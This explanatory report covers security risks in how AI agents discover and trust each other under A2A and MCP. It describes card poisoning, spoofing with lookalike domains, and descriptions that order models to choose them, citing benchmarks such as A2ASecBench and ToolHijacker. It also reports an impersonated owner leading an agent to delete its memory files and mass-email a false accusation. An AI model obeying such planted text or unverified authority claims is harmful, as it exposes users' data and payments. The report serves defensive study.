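# Security risks in how AI agents discover and trust each other

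## How agents find each other and what they take on trust

Agent discovery is the step in which one AI agent finds another, reads a description of it and decides whether to give it work. An AI agent here means a program built around a large language model that calls software tools, follows a task over several steps and chooses each step without a person approving it. The client agent is the one looking for help with a task, and the provider agent is the one offering it. Because discovery happens before the client agent hands over the task, the client agent has to judge a provider almost entirely by the description its operator has written.

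An agent delegates to another because the other has something it lacks, such as a database, specialised hardware or permission to act inside somebody's systems. A travel assistant, for example, needs a hotel group's agent to check which rooms are free tonight and book one. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* describes FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which requires very large genetic databases and particular graphics processors. A researcher's general-purpose agent sends FoldRun the protein sequence, and FoldRun chooses among several prediction models and returns the result. The post is promotional, and it doesn't address how agents find each other, because a person adds FoldRun to the system by name. The security problem grows when the client agent picks its own helpers from candidates that nobody on its side has reviewed.

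### A2A and MCP

FoldRun receives its work over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents that Google released in April 2025. An older standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from the AI company Anthropic, connects AI applications to tools and data sources. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and A2A covers how an agent delegates work to another agent, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developers' guide on the site of the foundation that now hosts both standards.

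MCP and A2A differ in how much the caller hands over. An agent that uses a tool through MCP still does its own planning, while an agent that delegates a task through A2A leaves the planning to the provider. The A2A client gets a card, a task number and status reports, but never sees the provider's tools, memory, model or reasoning. One program often uses both standards. For example, a hotel agent might accept a booking request over A2A and then look up free rooms through MCP. The standards also share a weakness, because both rely on written descriptions that a language model reads, so tests on one are often relevant to the other.

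Google controlled A2A for about two months before transferring the specification and its accompanying software in June 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google listed Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other companies in the new project. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. The project froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026. On August 17, 2026, it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP and where the Linux Foundation's governance continues. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) officially announced the move ten days later. Debate over changes to the security rules therefore takes place in published steering meetings rather than inside one vendor.

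It is harder to say how widely companies use the protocol. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* counts organisations, not running agents. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 public agent cards, but their search could not find agents inside company networks.

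### From the user's request to the first message

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a room in Lisbon for two nights from November 12, at under 150 euros a night. The assistant, called the client agent, first needs the addresses of possible providers. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a sequence in which the user supplies these addresses with the task, but they can also come from a catalogue or a settings file. The client sends an ordinary web request to each address and gets back an agent card, a JSON file in which the provider states its name, skills, address and login requirements.

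Most of the trouble starts when the client's software copies the card's free text into the model's context window, the text the model works from. The provider's description of itself then sits in the same place as the user's request and the client's own instructions. The model compares the candidates and picks one without a person reviewing the cards.

Ordinary code then takes over again. It goes down the card's list of interfaces, picks the first one whose transport it supports, and sends the first message to that interface's address. This message contains the task, with its dates and budget, and the guest's name and payment details soon follow. In Ghumare's Python example, the client does all this in three calls. The first fetches the card, the second builds a connection from it, and the third sends the message and follows the replies. None of these calls checks who published the card.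 The second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) adds that check as a separate measure and says a team that adopts only one measure should choose this one, because an unverified card sends the client to a URL that a stranger chose.

A2A leaves the choice of agent to the client's developer. The standard gives a skill a name, tags and examples but no formal meaning, so, as Ghumare points out, developers must match tasks to agents with a language model or a hand-written routing table. A routing table doesn't use the prose in an agent's card, so that prose can't affect the decision. Most attacks on discovery assume that the client uses a language model, which chooses mainly on the basis of that prose.

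### Three ways to find a card

A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three routes to a card, and each of them asks the client to trust somebody different.

A public agent publishes its card on its own domain at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so whoever controls the domain also controls the card. Any client or crawler that knows the domain can fetch the card without asking anyone else, but a client still has to learn the domain from somewhere.

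Companies and marketplaces tend to prefer a curated registry, a catalogue that clients can search by skill, tag or provider. Providers submit their cards, and the registry returns the ones that match. A good registry can vet newcomers, refuse access and show different cards to different clients. Clients then rely on the operator to have done the vetting. The designers expect operators to curate the catalogue, but A2A has no rule about what an operator must check before listing an agent.

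The third route is direct configuration, where a developer writes the provider's details into the client's settings. Changes on the provider's side may require changes to the client, and this method can't find new providers. A person did choose the provider, but how much protection that gives depends on what the developer stored. A client that stores the full card keeps the version the developer looked at, while one that stores only the card's address fetches the current version, which the provider or an intruder on the provider's server may have changed.

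### What a card contains

Here is an invented card for a hotel-booking agent. Real cards give full HTTPS addresses, which are shortened here.

```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Stay Booking Agent",
  "description": "Finds and books hotel rooms in 40 European cities.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Harbour Stay Ltd",
    "url": "harbourstay.example"
  },
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
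    { "url": "agent.harbourstay.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "book-room",
      "name": "Book a room",
      "description": "Reserves a room for given dates, city and budget.",
      "tags": ["hotel", "booking", "travel"],
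      "examples": ["Two nights in Lisbon from 12 November"] }
  ]
}
```

Version 1.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 top-level fields for a card and requires 8 of them. The invented card above includes all 8: the name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, default input formats, default output formats and skills. It also includes the optional provider field. It leaves out the other five optional fields, which are a link to documentation, an icon, the login methods, the login requirements and the signatures.

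Guirao Aguilera and colleagues class four of the 14 fields as free text that a language model reads: the name, description, provider and skills. The skills contain by far the most prose, because each has its own name, description, tags and sample requests, and a card can list any number of them. Ghumare tells developers that a routing agent reads the skills when deciding whether to send work, and that the sample requests are therefore closer to product copy than to documentation.

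The count of four is slightly low. In the specification, the capabilities field can list protocol extensions, each with a description in plain language, and every login method can have a description too. A client that pastes the whole card into its model, which is easy to program, includes those descriptions. A provider can also keep a fuller card for clients that have logged in, so the public card may be only part of what the model reads.

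### Why reading a card is risky

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. It is possible because the model receives everything as one sequence of text. A developer may intend the model to follow the client's instructions and treat the agent card only as information. Models have learned to respect that distinction much of the time, but nothing in the way they process text enforces it, so a sentence that looks enough like an instruction can get the model to obey it. When the text comes from outside material that the model fetches, such as a web page or an email, researchers call it indirect prompt injection. Card poisoning is indirect prompt injection through an agent card.

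Attempts to steer a model are harder to filter out of cards than out of web pages. A program that summarises web pages can, in principle, ignore every such attempt. But a card's legitimate purpose is to persuade a client agent that its provider is the right one, for example for a hotel booking, so a filter that removed everything meant to influence the choice would leave the client with no basis for choosing. The model also reads a card's text before it compares candidates, so a poisoned card may affect the client's behaviour even if the client never sends its publisher a task.

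### What the standard leaves optional

Trust by default means that a client can comply fully with A2A and still hand a task to a provider it has verified almost nothing about. A card signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. Under the specification, publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In the internet standards vocabulary that the specification uses, "MAY" marks a free choice, "SHOULD" a strong recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason, and "MUST" an obligation.

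The A2A Protocol specification recommends verifying a card's signature but offers no test of whether the card's content is true or safe. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues write that the specification gives no binding guidance on judging a card beyond whether it has the right format. That is right about the content but slightly too strong, given the recommendation to verify. As long as signing is optional, though, a client that insists on signatures shuts out every honest provider that hasn't signed its card.

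Software that implements the standard offers the same choices. In AG2, a framework for building agents, one setting makes a server sign its card and another makes a client verify the cards it fetches. AG2's *Card Signing* describes the two settings as opt-in and independent, so a provider can sign its card while its clients never check the signature.

A provider need not declare a login method, but if it does, the A2A Protocol specification requires it to authenticate every incoming request accordingly. Login mostly establishes who the client is, and a fraudulent hotel agent can demand a login like any other. The client gets one assurance about the provider, because interface addresses in production must use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. HTTPS ties the connection to a domain name, but this does not show whether the domain belongs to the company named in the card.

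The standard also sets no common interface for registries. An earlier edition of the A2A Protocol discovery guide, which used an older file name for cards, described such an interface as possible future work. A later edition, which uses the current file name, says the community is still exploring it. Each registry therefore answers searches in its own way, and a client has no standard way to ask whether the operator checked a provider's identity or merely accepted a form.

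### Four questions about a card

It is tempting to ask simply whether a card is trustworthy. That runs together four things, and a defence that settles one of them often does nothing for the others:

- Who published the card?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Are its claims true?
- Will the agent behave as the card describes?

The invented card names Harbour Stay Ltd as its publisher, but anyone can type that name into the organisation field. The domain name is of limited help. The sample card in the A2A Protocol specification has the agent's address on one domain and the provider's website on another, which is normal for a company that rents its servers or runs several brands. A client that treated every mismatch as a sign of fraud would reject many honest cards.

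Signatures are good at exposing alterations. If Harbour Stay signs its card and somebody later changes the booking address, a client that checks the signature will notice. But the check identifies the signer only as the holder of a certain key. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to delegate to the organisation behind the key.

Cryptography cannot verify that a card's claims are true. Harbour Stay can sign a card that advertises 40 cities when it serves 12. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card from its real publisher may still contain deceptive claims, or instructions aimed at the client's model. A client can test some claims directly, for example by searching for a room in one of the 40 cities. Testing others, such as how often bookings go wrong, would take months of records.

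An agent's behaviour can be harmful even if every sentence in its card is true. Harbour Stay's agent might book the room the guest wanted and then sell the guest's details, and the card has no field for disclosing this. The operator can also replace the model or code behind the address without changing the card. Because A2A treats the provider as opaque by design, the client cannot inspect the agent to detect either problem.

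### Who would attack discovery

In April 2025, the month the A2A protocol was released, Habler and colleagues published *Building a Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, which included the risks of discovering agents through cards in its threat analysis. In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks, included "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) in its Top 10 for agentic applications. This category covers both discovery and the messages that agents exchange once they are working together.

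Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker who might exploit discovery. One publishes a malicious agent from the start. This attacker registers a domain, puts a card at the standard path and waits for it to be found, or submits the card to a registry. This takes few resources, since the path is public knowledge and the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The attacker writes every free-text field, can make sure the card passes every format check and can sign it with their own key. A signature check then correctly confirms that the card is intact and comes from the holder of that key.

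The other attacker takes over a legitimate provider and replaces its card. This is harder to do but more damaging, because the attacker inherits the trust the provider has earned. If a company has vetted Harbour Stay and put its domain on a list of approved providers, the intruder's card will pass a check against that list. A signature can help if the intruder controls the web server but not the signing key, and if clients require a signature. If they don't, the intruder can publish the new card unsigned. An intruder who also has the key can produce a card that no check on its origin can distinguish from the real one. The specification encourages clients to store a copy of a card until it expires, so some may keep using the intruder's card for a while after Harbour Stay restores its own.

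## Impersonating a known agent

An attacker who can't break into Harbour Stay's server can still publish a card that looks like Harbour Stay's. This takes little effort, because the attacker can copy the public card and change only the address where clients send tasks. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for A2A systems, calls this AgentCard spoofing. In its threat model, the attacker needs to know how a registry accepts entries, which fields a card has and how people usually name agents, none of which is hard to find out.

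### Lookalike cards and domains

The address is also the one part of the card that the attacker can't copy exactly, because only one party at a time can hold a domain name. So the attacker registers a name that a reader will mistake for the original. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents*, a post on the software vendor Solo.io's site, gives the example of a finance agent's domain in which a zero replaces the letter "o".

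Another of its examples is harder to spot because it replaces a dot with a hyphen. Whoever holds a domain also controls every name that ends in a dot followed by that domain. So `agent.harbourstay.example` belongs to Harbour Stay, but `agent-harbourstay.example` is a separate domain that anyone could have registered. An attacker can also put the victim's whole domain at the front of a longer name that ends in the attacker's own domain. A person reading left to right sees the familiar part first, but the end of the name determines who controls it.

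Attackers can use lookalike characters in names as well as addresses. The Cyrillic alphabet has letters that look the same on screen as the Latin "a", "e" and "o" but have different character codes. A registry that only rejects exact duplicates will therefore accept a second "Harbour Stay Booking Agent" with one Cyrillic letter in it, and a person checking the list will see two identical names. Someone would have to write and run a program that checks for mixed alphabets, but it would easily catch this.

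An attacker can often use an agent's exact name instead of swapping in a lookalike Cyrillic letter. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* points out that A2A has no central registry, so no single body assigns agent names or stops two companies from using the same one. The guide also lists A2A's optional card signatures as a cause of spoofing.

### A booking that goes to the wrong server

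Suppose the travel assistant searches a registry for hotel-booking agents and gets back Harbour Stay's card and a copy of it. The copy has the same name, skills and sample requests, but its interface address is on `agent-harbourstay.example`. Both cards fit the request, and the assistant's model picks the copy.

After that, the client's software works as its developer intended. It takes the address from the chosen card and opens an encrypted connection. The attacker owns the lookalike domain and can get a valid certificate for it, so the HTTPS check passes. The client then sends the attacker the task, including the city, dates and budget.

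The attacker's server can now request more information by putting the task into A2A's "input-required" state, which pauses the work until the user responds. A real hotel agent would use this state to ask for the guest's name and payment details, so the attacker's request looks normal to the assistant and the user.

Once the attacker has the details, the server can return an error, and the assistant will probably try another provider. The server can also pass the booking on to the real Harbour Stay and send back a real confirmation. The guest then gets a room in Lisbon and has no reason to suspect anything until somebody misuses the card.

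### What A2ASecBench tests

Li and colleagues presented A2ASecBench at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They started from the official A2A sample system, in which a host agent receives the user's request and passes work to three remote agents over A2A. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

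The benchmark has six attacks, two of which exploit discovery. One is spoofing, and the other is capability cloaking, in which a provider's card leaves out abilities that the running agent has. The other four exploit what happens after a task starts:

- Cycle overflow sends a request that makes agents refine each other's results without end.
- Half-open task flooding starts many tasks that wait for input and never supplies it.
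- Agent-side request forgery gets an agent to fetch data from inside its own private network.
- Artifact-triggered script injection hides code in a returned file so that it runs in the user's browser.

Spoofing looked like the weakest of the six attacks, with success rates of 82.0% in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. The other five succeeded in 100% of trials in all three domains.

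The spoofing figures come from a different kind of test. In each trial, a language model wrote a card for an invented agent and then produced ten altered copies of it. The model under test had to pick the original, and any other answer counted as a success for the attacker. Each domain had 100 trials, and the reported rates are averages over five models. According to Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were highly vulnerable, while Grok 4 did best but still failed in some cases.

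They also tried spoofing on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), another open standard for communication between agents, which uses "agent descriptions" as its cards. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. They couldn't run it on LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents, because the developer connects the agents in advance, so they never search for each other and a fake card can't mislead them.

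### How much better than guessing?

Most of the 82% attack success rate comes from the design of the test. Only one of the eleven cards was genuine, so a model that picked at random would be wrong about 91% of the time. The models picked the genuine card in about 18% of trials, twice the 9% expected from guessing. With 300 trials, that difference is too large to be luck, though 18% is still a poor score.

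The average may also hide large differences between models. Four models that guessed and a fifth that was wrong only 47% of the time would produce the same 82% average. So the result doesn't show that models in general have some ability to recognise a genuine card.

An appendix to *A2ASecBench* varies the number of altered copies. Li and colleagues describe a strong upward trend and conclude that a handful of copies is enough to make discovery fail almost every time. The table below compares their results with what guessing would produce.

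| Altered copies | Wrong picks in the test | Wrong picks by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main test, average) | 82% | 91% |
| 10 (ranking test) | 99% | 91% |

Most of the upward trend is arithmetic, because adding wrong answers to a multiple-choice question makes a wrong pick more likely whatever the model does. The two rows for ten copies are also hard to reconcile, since there were fewer errors in the main test with ten copies than in the appendix with only five. Different models or instructions could explain this, but the appendix doesn't specify either.

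In the ranking test, where models put the cards in order, an altered copy came first 99% of the time. Yet the genuine card made the top five 62% of the time, compared with about 45% for a random order. One possible reason it often ranked high but almost never first is that one of the alterations raises the agent's version number, and a model may reasonably take the higher number for an update.

On ANP, an altered description came first in every trial of the ranking test. The test's other two figures, 81.25% and 18.75%, are exact sixteenths, so there may have been as few as 16 trials. With 16 trials, random guessing would get every one wrong about one time in five.

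### Can the text show which card is genuine?

The instructions that Li and colleagues gave the models make the scores harder to interpret. The paper prints two versions. The plain version tells the model to choose a card that has the skills for the task and can complete it with the fewest assumptions, but doesn't mention fakes. Since the copies advertise the same skills as the original, almost any of the cards is a good choice under those instructions.

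The security version warns about near-duplicates and lists seven checks, including that the card has a valid signature, that its address uses HTTPS with a valid certificate and that no registry has revoked it. A model that has only the text of the cards can't do most of these checks. The template for the genuine cards has no signature field and uses unencrypted addresses, so a model that followed the instructions strictly would have to reject the genuine card too. The instructions allow it to answer that no card qualifies. In real use that would be the safe answer, but the benchmark counts it as a win for the attacker.

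It also matters what the copies changed. The paper lists nine kinds of alteration:

- a Cyrillic letter in the agent's name, its description, a skill's name or a skill's identifier (four kinds)
- an extra domain at the end of the host name in the main address
- a slightly different spelling of the transport method
- a different version number for the agent
- a different version number for the protocol
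- a reversed yes-or-no setting for one of the capabilities

Only the alteration to the host name would send a task to another server. A client that chose any of the other eight copies would still contact the genuine agent, or would fail to connect. An 82% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 82% of tasks would have reached an attacker. (The instructions also show the model ten cards where the paper's description of the test has eleven, which would put the guessing rate at 90%.)

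A careful reader could spot some of these changes, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word, a host name with an unexpected ending, or a transport method that the standard doesn't recognise. Changes to the version number or the capability setting leave no such traces. Version 1.0.1 looks as genuine as version 1.0.0 unless the reader already knows which one the company released.

A short program could solve the puzzle as Li and colleagues set it. Each copy differs from the original in one place, so the original is the card that agrees with the majority in every field. This works only because the copies all differ from each other. An attacker with several accounts could submit the same fake five times, and the majority would then match the fake.

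A real attacker would also have no reason to add a Cyrillic letter or change a version number, because the best fake is an exact copy of the card with a new address. The client would then have two cards that differ only in where they send the task, and it couldn't tell from the text which address belongs to Harbour Stay. All five models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at noticing odd characters, but that wouldn't help against an exact copy. The client needs something from outside the card, such as a domain it already knows or a key it has already linked to the company.

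So the spoofing result is weak evidence about how well particular models detect fakes, but better evidence that developers shouldn't give a model this job.

### Official names on ClawHub

A registry can supply some of that outside evidence by controlling who publishes under which name. This only helps if the registry enforces this control for every entry. In June 2026 it turned out that ClawHub, a catalogue of add-ons for OpenClaw and other agents, had not done so. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own machine.

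Plugins on ClawHub can have a scope, a prefix such as `@openclaw/` that indicates who published the package. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub had not restricted its official scopes to their owners for every existing package. Manifold Security, a security company, found 23 plugins under `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` that belonged to unrelated accounts, and all 23 could execute code. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the catalogue had 1,508 plugins, of which 557 were scoped, so about 4% of the scoped plugins used an official scope without belonging to its owner.

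DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a Chinese news item, reports no evidence of malicious code in the plugins that used the false scope. The risk is that people who trust the official prefix may install a plugin without looking at it, and once it has enough users, its owner can publish a harmful update under the same name.

According to DoNews, the ClawHub registry tightened its control over names on June 17, the day Manifold Security published its findings, and had removed all the plugins involved by June 19. It also opened a process for brands to claim their names. The DoNews text is labeled as AI-generated, so the dates are less certain than the counts.

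Misspelt names had already caused damage on the same registry. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, February 2026) describes Koi Security's audit of 2,857 skills, another kind of add-on that ClawHub lists. Koi found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Some had names one or two letters away from "clawhub", while others posed as cryptocurrency wallets or video tools. For 335 of the malicious skills, the documentation included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing passwords and other data. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill.

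A careful user could have caught the misspelt names in February, but the plugins in June had the official prefix spelt correctly, so checking the spelling would have made a user trust them more. ClawHub lists add-ons rather than provider agents, and a bad add-on runs on the user's own machine instead of receiving a task on a remote server. But a registry of agent cards has the same weakness if it lets publishers fill in their own organisation name.

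### Callers who give a false identity

An attacker can also send a provider a request while posing as a trusted client or the agent's owner. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes attackers who tamper with credentials or take over a legitimate agent's identifier where a protocol's authentication is weak. It also cites research in which malicious agents chose their targets through A2A discovery, finding agents with access to particular tools and then attacking a database through them.

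The crudest form of impersonation requires no stolen credentials. In *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, the attacker adds a sentence to a request claiming that it comes from someone in authority, such as an administrator. A model with no other information about the sender can only judge whether the claim sounds plausible.

Developers also make mistakes with the obvious solution, which is to check callers in ordinary code. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, tested the official implementation of CORAL, a protocol for agents that can hire and pay each other. They found authentication and authorisation failures at the gateway through which agents connect, even though they considered the protocol's design robust. They assessed A2A only from published literature, so their tests do not cover A2A software.

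The most detailed account of impersonation is in *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). They set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents talked to people and to each other mainly on Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

One of the agents, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which does not change with the display name, was not Chris's, and refused again.

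The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, or the suspicions it had recorded. It accepted the researcher as Chris because of the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, Ash began preparing to shut down its system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description. The researcher also changed the agent's name and who had administrative access to it.

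After the two weeks ended, the researchers used the same method to see how far a false message would spread. Posing as Chris, one of them told Ash about an invented emergency, accused a named person of planning to harm others and asked Ash to warn everybody it could. Ash emailed its full list of contacts, and within minutes other participants were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a suspension unrelated to the experiment stopped it.

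These are single cases with one agent, and they give no success rate. Shapira and colleagues say that several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded. The caller was a person on a chat service, not another agent using A2A. An A2A provider that requires a login would at least check the caller's credentials before its model read the request. A provider without a login requirement would have to rely on the message itself, much as Ash did.

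Ash failed in the private channel because it had nothing reliable to check the name against. A model can't pick the genuine card from its text for the same reason. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. That would help on Discord, where every account has such an ID. They expect it to be much harder for agents that work across several platforms, where there may be no stable identifier to store.

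## Winning tasks with exaggerated descriptions

An attacker can take bookings from Harbour Stay without impersonating it. The attacker can publish an agent under its own name, at its own address, and describe it as better than every other hotel agent. The agent would pass a signature or domain check, because the attacker hasn't lied about who runs it.

Exaggeration works because the client agent's model has little to compare except the operators' own descriptions. Suppose one operator's card advertises hotel rooms in Portugal and another's advertises the best price in every city, instantly, for any traveller. The model has to guess which agent will do the job better without any record of past bookings. It can't tell a modest description of a good agent from an accurate description of a poor one. An operator who adds a false claim therefore risks very little and may win the task. Guirao Aguilera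 and colleagues list both exaggerated skills and ranking manipulation among attacks on cards, and at least one public card contains a request to be the top recommendation.

### The SpiderLabs demonstration

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a 2025 demonstration by a consultant at SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. The consultant set up a client agent and four provider agents on one computer. One provider repeated the user's words, one gave the weather and one converted currencies. The description of the fourth, RogueAgent, combined a boast that it did everything well with a request to always choose it. The client's model had instructions to pick the most appropriate agent based on the cards.

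The consultant then asked what one pound was worth in dollars, and the model chose RogueAgent over the currency converter.

The user had asked for a single exchange rate. In its written reasoning, the model ruled out the repeater and the weather agent and concluded that the converter was the most appropriate agent. It still chose RogueAgent, because an agent that could do everything would also cover anything else the user might need.

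In its reasoning, the model also called RogueAgent's description "the instruction", as if the client's developer had written it. So the model was responding to an order as well as a boast, and a single run can't show which mattered more.

In LevelBlue's attack scenario, an intruder has already broken into one agent inside a company. That agent receives only the tasks that suit it, so the intruder rewrites its card to attract the rest. The intruder can then read users' requests and control the answers. For example, the intruder could report that a pound is worth 100 dollars, but a small change to the real rate would be more useful because nobody would notice it. If another program uses the false rate to make a payment, somebody loses money.

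The post is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. It reports one successful run with hard-coded replies from the providers, and gives neither a success rate nor the name of the model. The cards were also unusually short, without the list of skills that version 1.0 of A2A requires. Only one plain sentence described the converter, which might have won the task with a fuller card.

### How much a sentence is worth

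Researchers have measured the effect of wording much more carefully for tools than for agents. The studies below all test tools, using models from 2025 or earlier. The results probably carry over to agents, because a model reads a tool's name and description much as it reads an agent's card, but the percentages may differ.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the cleanest design, in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They gave a model a request and two tools that could handle it, identical except for a sentence added to one tool's description. They ran each request twice, swapping the order of the tools, for 516 tests per edit. The table shows each model's ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

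| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An order to use the tool at every opportunity | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A claim to be the most effective tool for the job | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both the order and the claim | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

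The first three rows help answer the question that the SpiderLabs run left open. Exaggerated claims win tasks even without a command, and for these two models they work better than a command alone. Removing every command from a description would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

Faghih and colleagues then extended the test to ten models. On average, the models correctly used the tool with both the order and the claim in its description in 82% of tests, and the plain tool in 7%. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers: it used the edited tool in 87% of tests and the plain one in none. But when the description had all six edits, including the same claim, o4-mini used the edited tool in only 45% of tests and the plain one in 38%. It isn't clear why the additional edits made the description less effective for o4-mini.

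The order in which candidates are listed can affect a model's choice as much as their descriptions do. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80% of tests and the second in 14%. A registry that always returns the same agent first may give it as large an advantage as an exaggerated description would. Shuffling the candidates before the model sees them removes this advantage with almost no overhead.

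*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among competing real services. It tested ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, each with five suitable tools. A model rewrote one tool's name and description over ten rounds, using reports of how often a copy of the same model chose it. The tool's share of requests rose from about 20% to 82% on DeepSeek, but only to 34% on Llama 3.1. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect because they come from the best of the ten rounds for each tool.

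On five of the six models, using the same block of boasts for every tool worked better than tailoring the descriptions. The boasts won 89% of requests on Grok 3 Mini, compared with 51% for the tailored descriptions.

In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had one MCP server compete with five others that offered the same service. By chance, it would have won about 17% of requests. After they added a sentence to the start of its tool description claiming that the tool was the best in the world, it won every request in almost all combinations of eight services and five models. Each combination had only ten requests, but the effect is too large and consistent to be luck. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports success rates above 70% for a similar claim, also with ten runs per case.

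*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with these findings. It examined how seven models chose among groups of five interchangeable tools when nobody was trying to influence them. The models had strong preferences, but promotional wording in the descriptions had little consistent effect on their choices. The best predictor was how closely a description matched the user's request, though it left most of the variation unexplained.

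The two findings can both be right. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 descriptions written by real companies, and few of those may have bluntly claimed to be the best. Such claims might have a large effect even if ordinary marketing language has little. If so, an honest company gains most by describing its service in the words that customers use, but operators who shamelessly claim to be the best gain more.

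### Getting onto the shortlist

RogueAgent had only three rivals, so the model could read every card. When a catalogue has thousands of entries, a program called a retriever first picks a shortlist. It converts the request and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the descriptions closest to the request. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to MCP, including descriptions stuffed with hundreds of common search terms so that the retriever scores them as closer to the request.

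A general boast may fail at this step. RogueAgent's description didn't mention currency, so a retriever would probably have ranked it well below the converter.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that gets a tool through both retrieval and selection. The attacker writes a tool description in two parts. The first closely matches the kind of request the attacker is targeting, so the retriever shortlists the tool. The second persuades the model to choose it from the shortlist.

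The attacker cannot see the target's model, retriever, catalogue or users' requests, so they build a practice version with invented requests and rival tools. In the simpler form of the attack, one model keeps rewriting the second part of the description, and another model acts as the practice target. The attacker keeps the versions that win most often, then publishes the best one.

Shi and colleagues tested this on two catalogues, one with 199 genuine tools and one with 9,650. For each catalogue, they chose seven tasks, wrote 100 versions of the request for each task, and added one malicious tool per task. With the simpler form of the attack, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96% of the time from the small catalogue and 85% from the large one. Across all eight models, the rates ranged from 78% to 99.7%.

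A further test on one task shows why the description needs both parts. With only the first part, the retriever shortlisted the tool every time, but GPT-4o chose it only 5% of the time. With only the second part, the tool made the shortlist 65% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it in 63% of all trials, or almost every time it was shortlisted. Cruder attacks mostly failed to reach the shortlist. A plain order to answer with the malicious tool's name succeeded in 4% of trials on the small catalogue.

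Training models to resist prompt injection did little to stop ToolHijacker. Shi and colleagues tested two models with such training, and both still chose the malicious tool more than 90% of the time under the simpler attack. One had learned to obey only instructions in a trusted part of its input, which doesn't help much against text that reads like an ordinary, relevant description. Filters that look for unnatural text caught at most one of the seven malicious descriptions that the simpler attack produced for each catalogue. They caught at most three of the seven from a more technical version, which uses the practice model's internal calculations to choose the wording.

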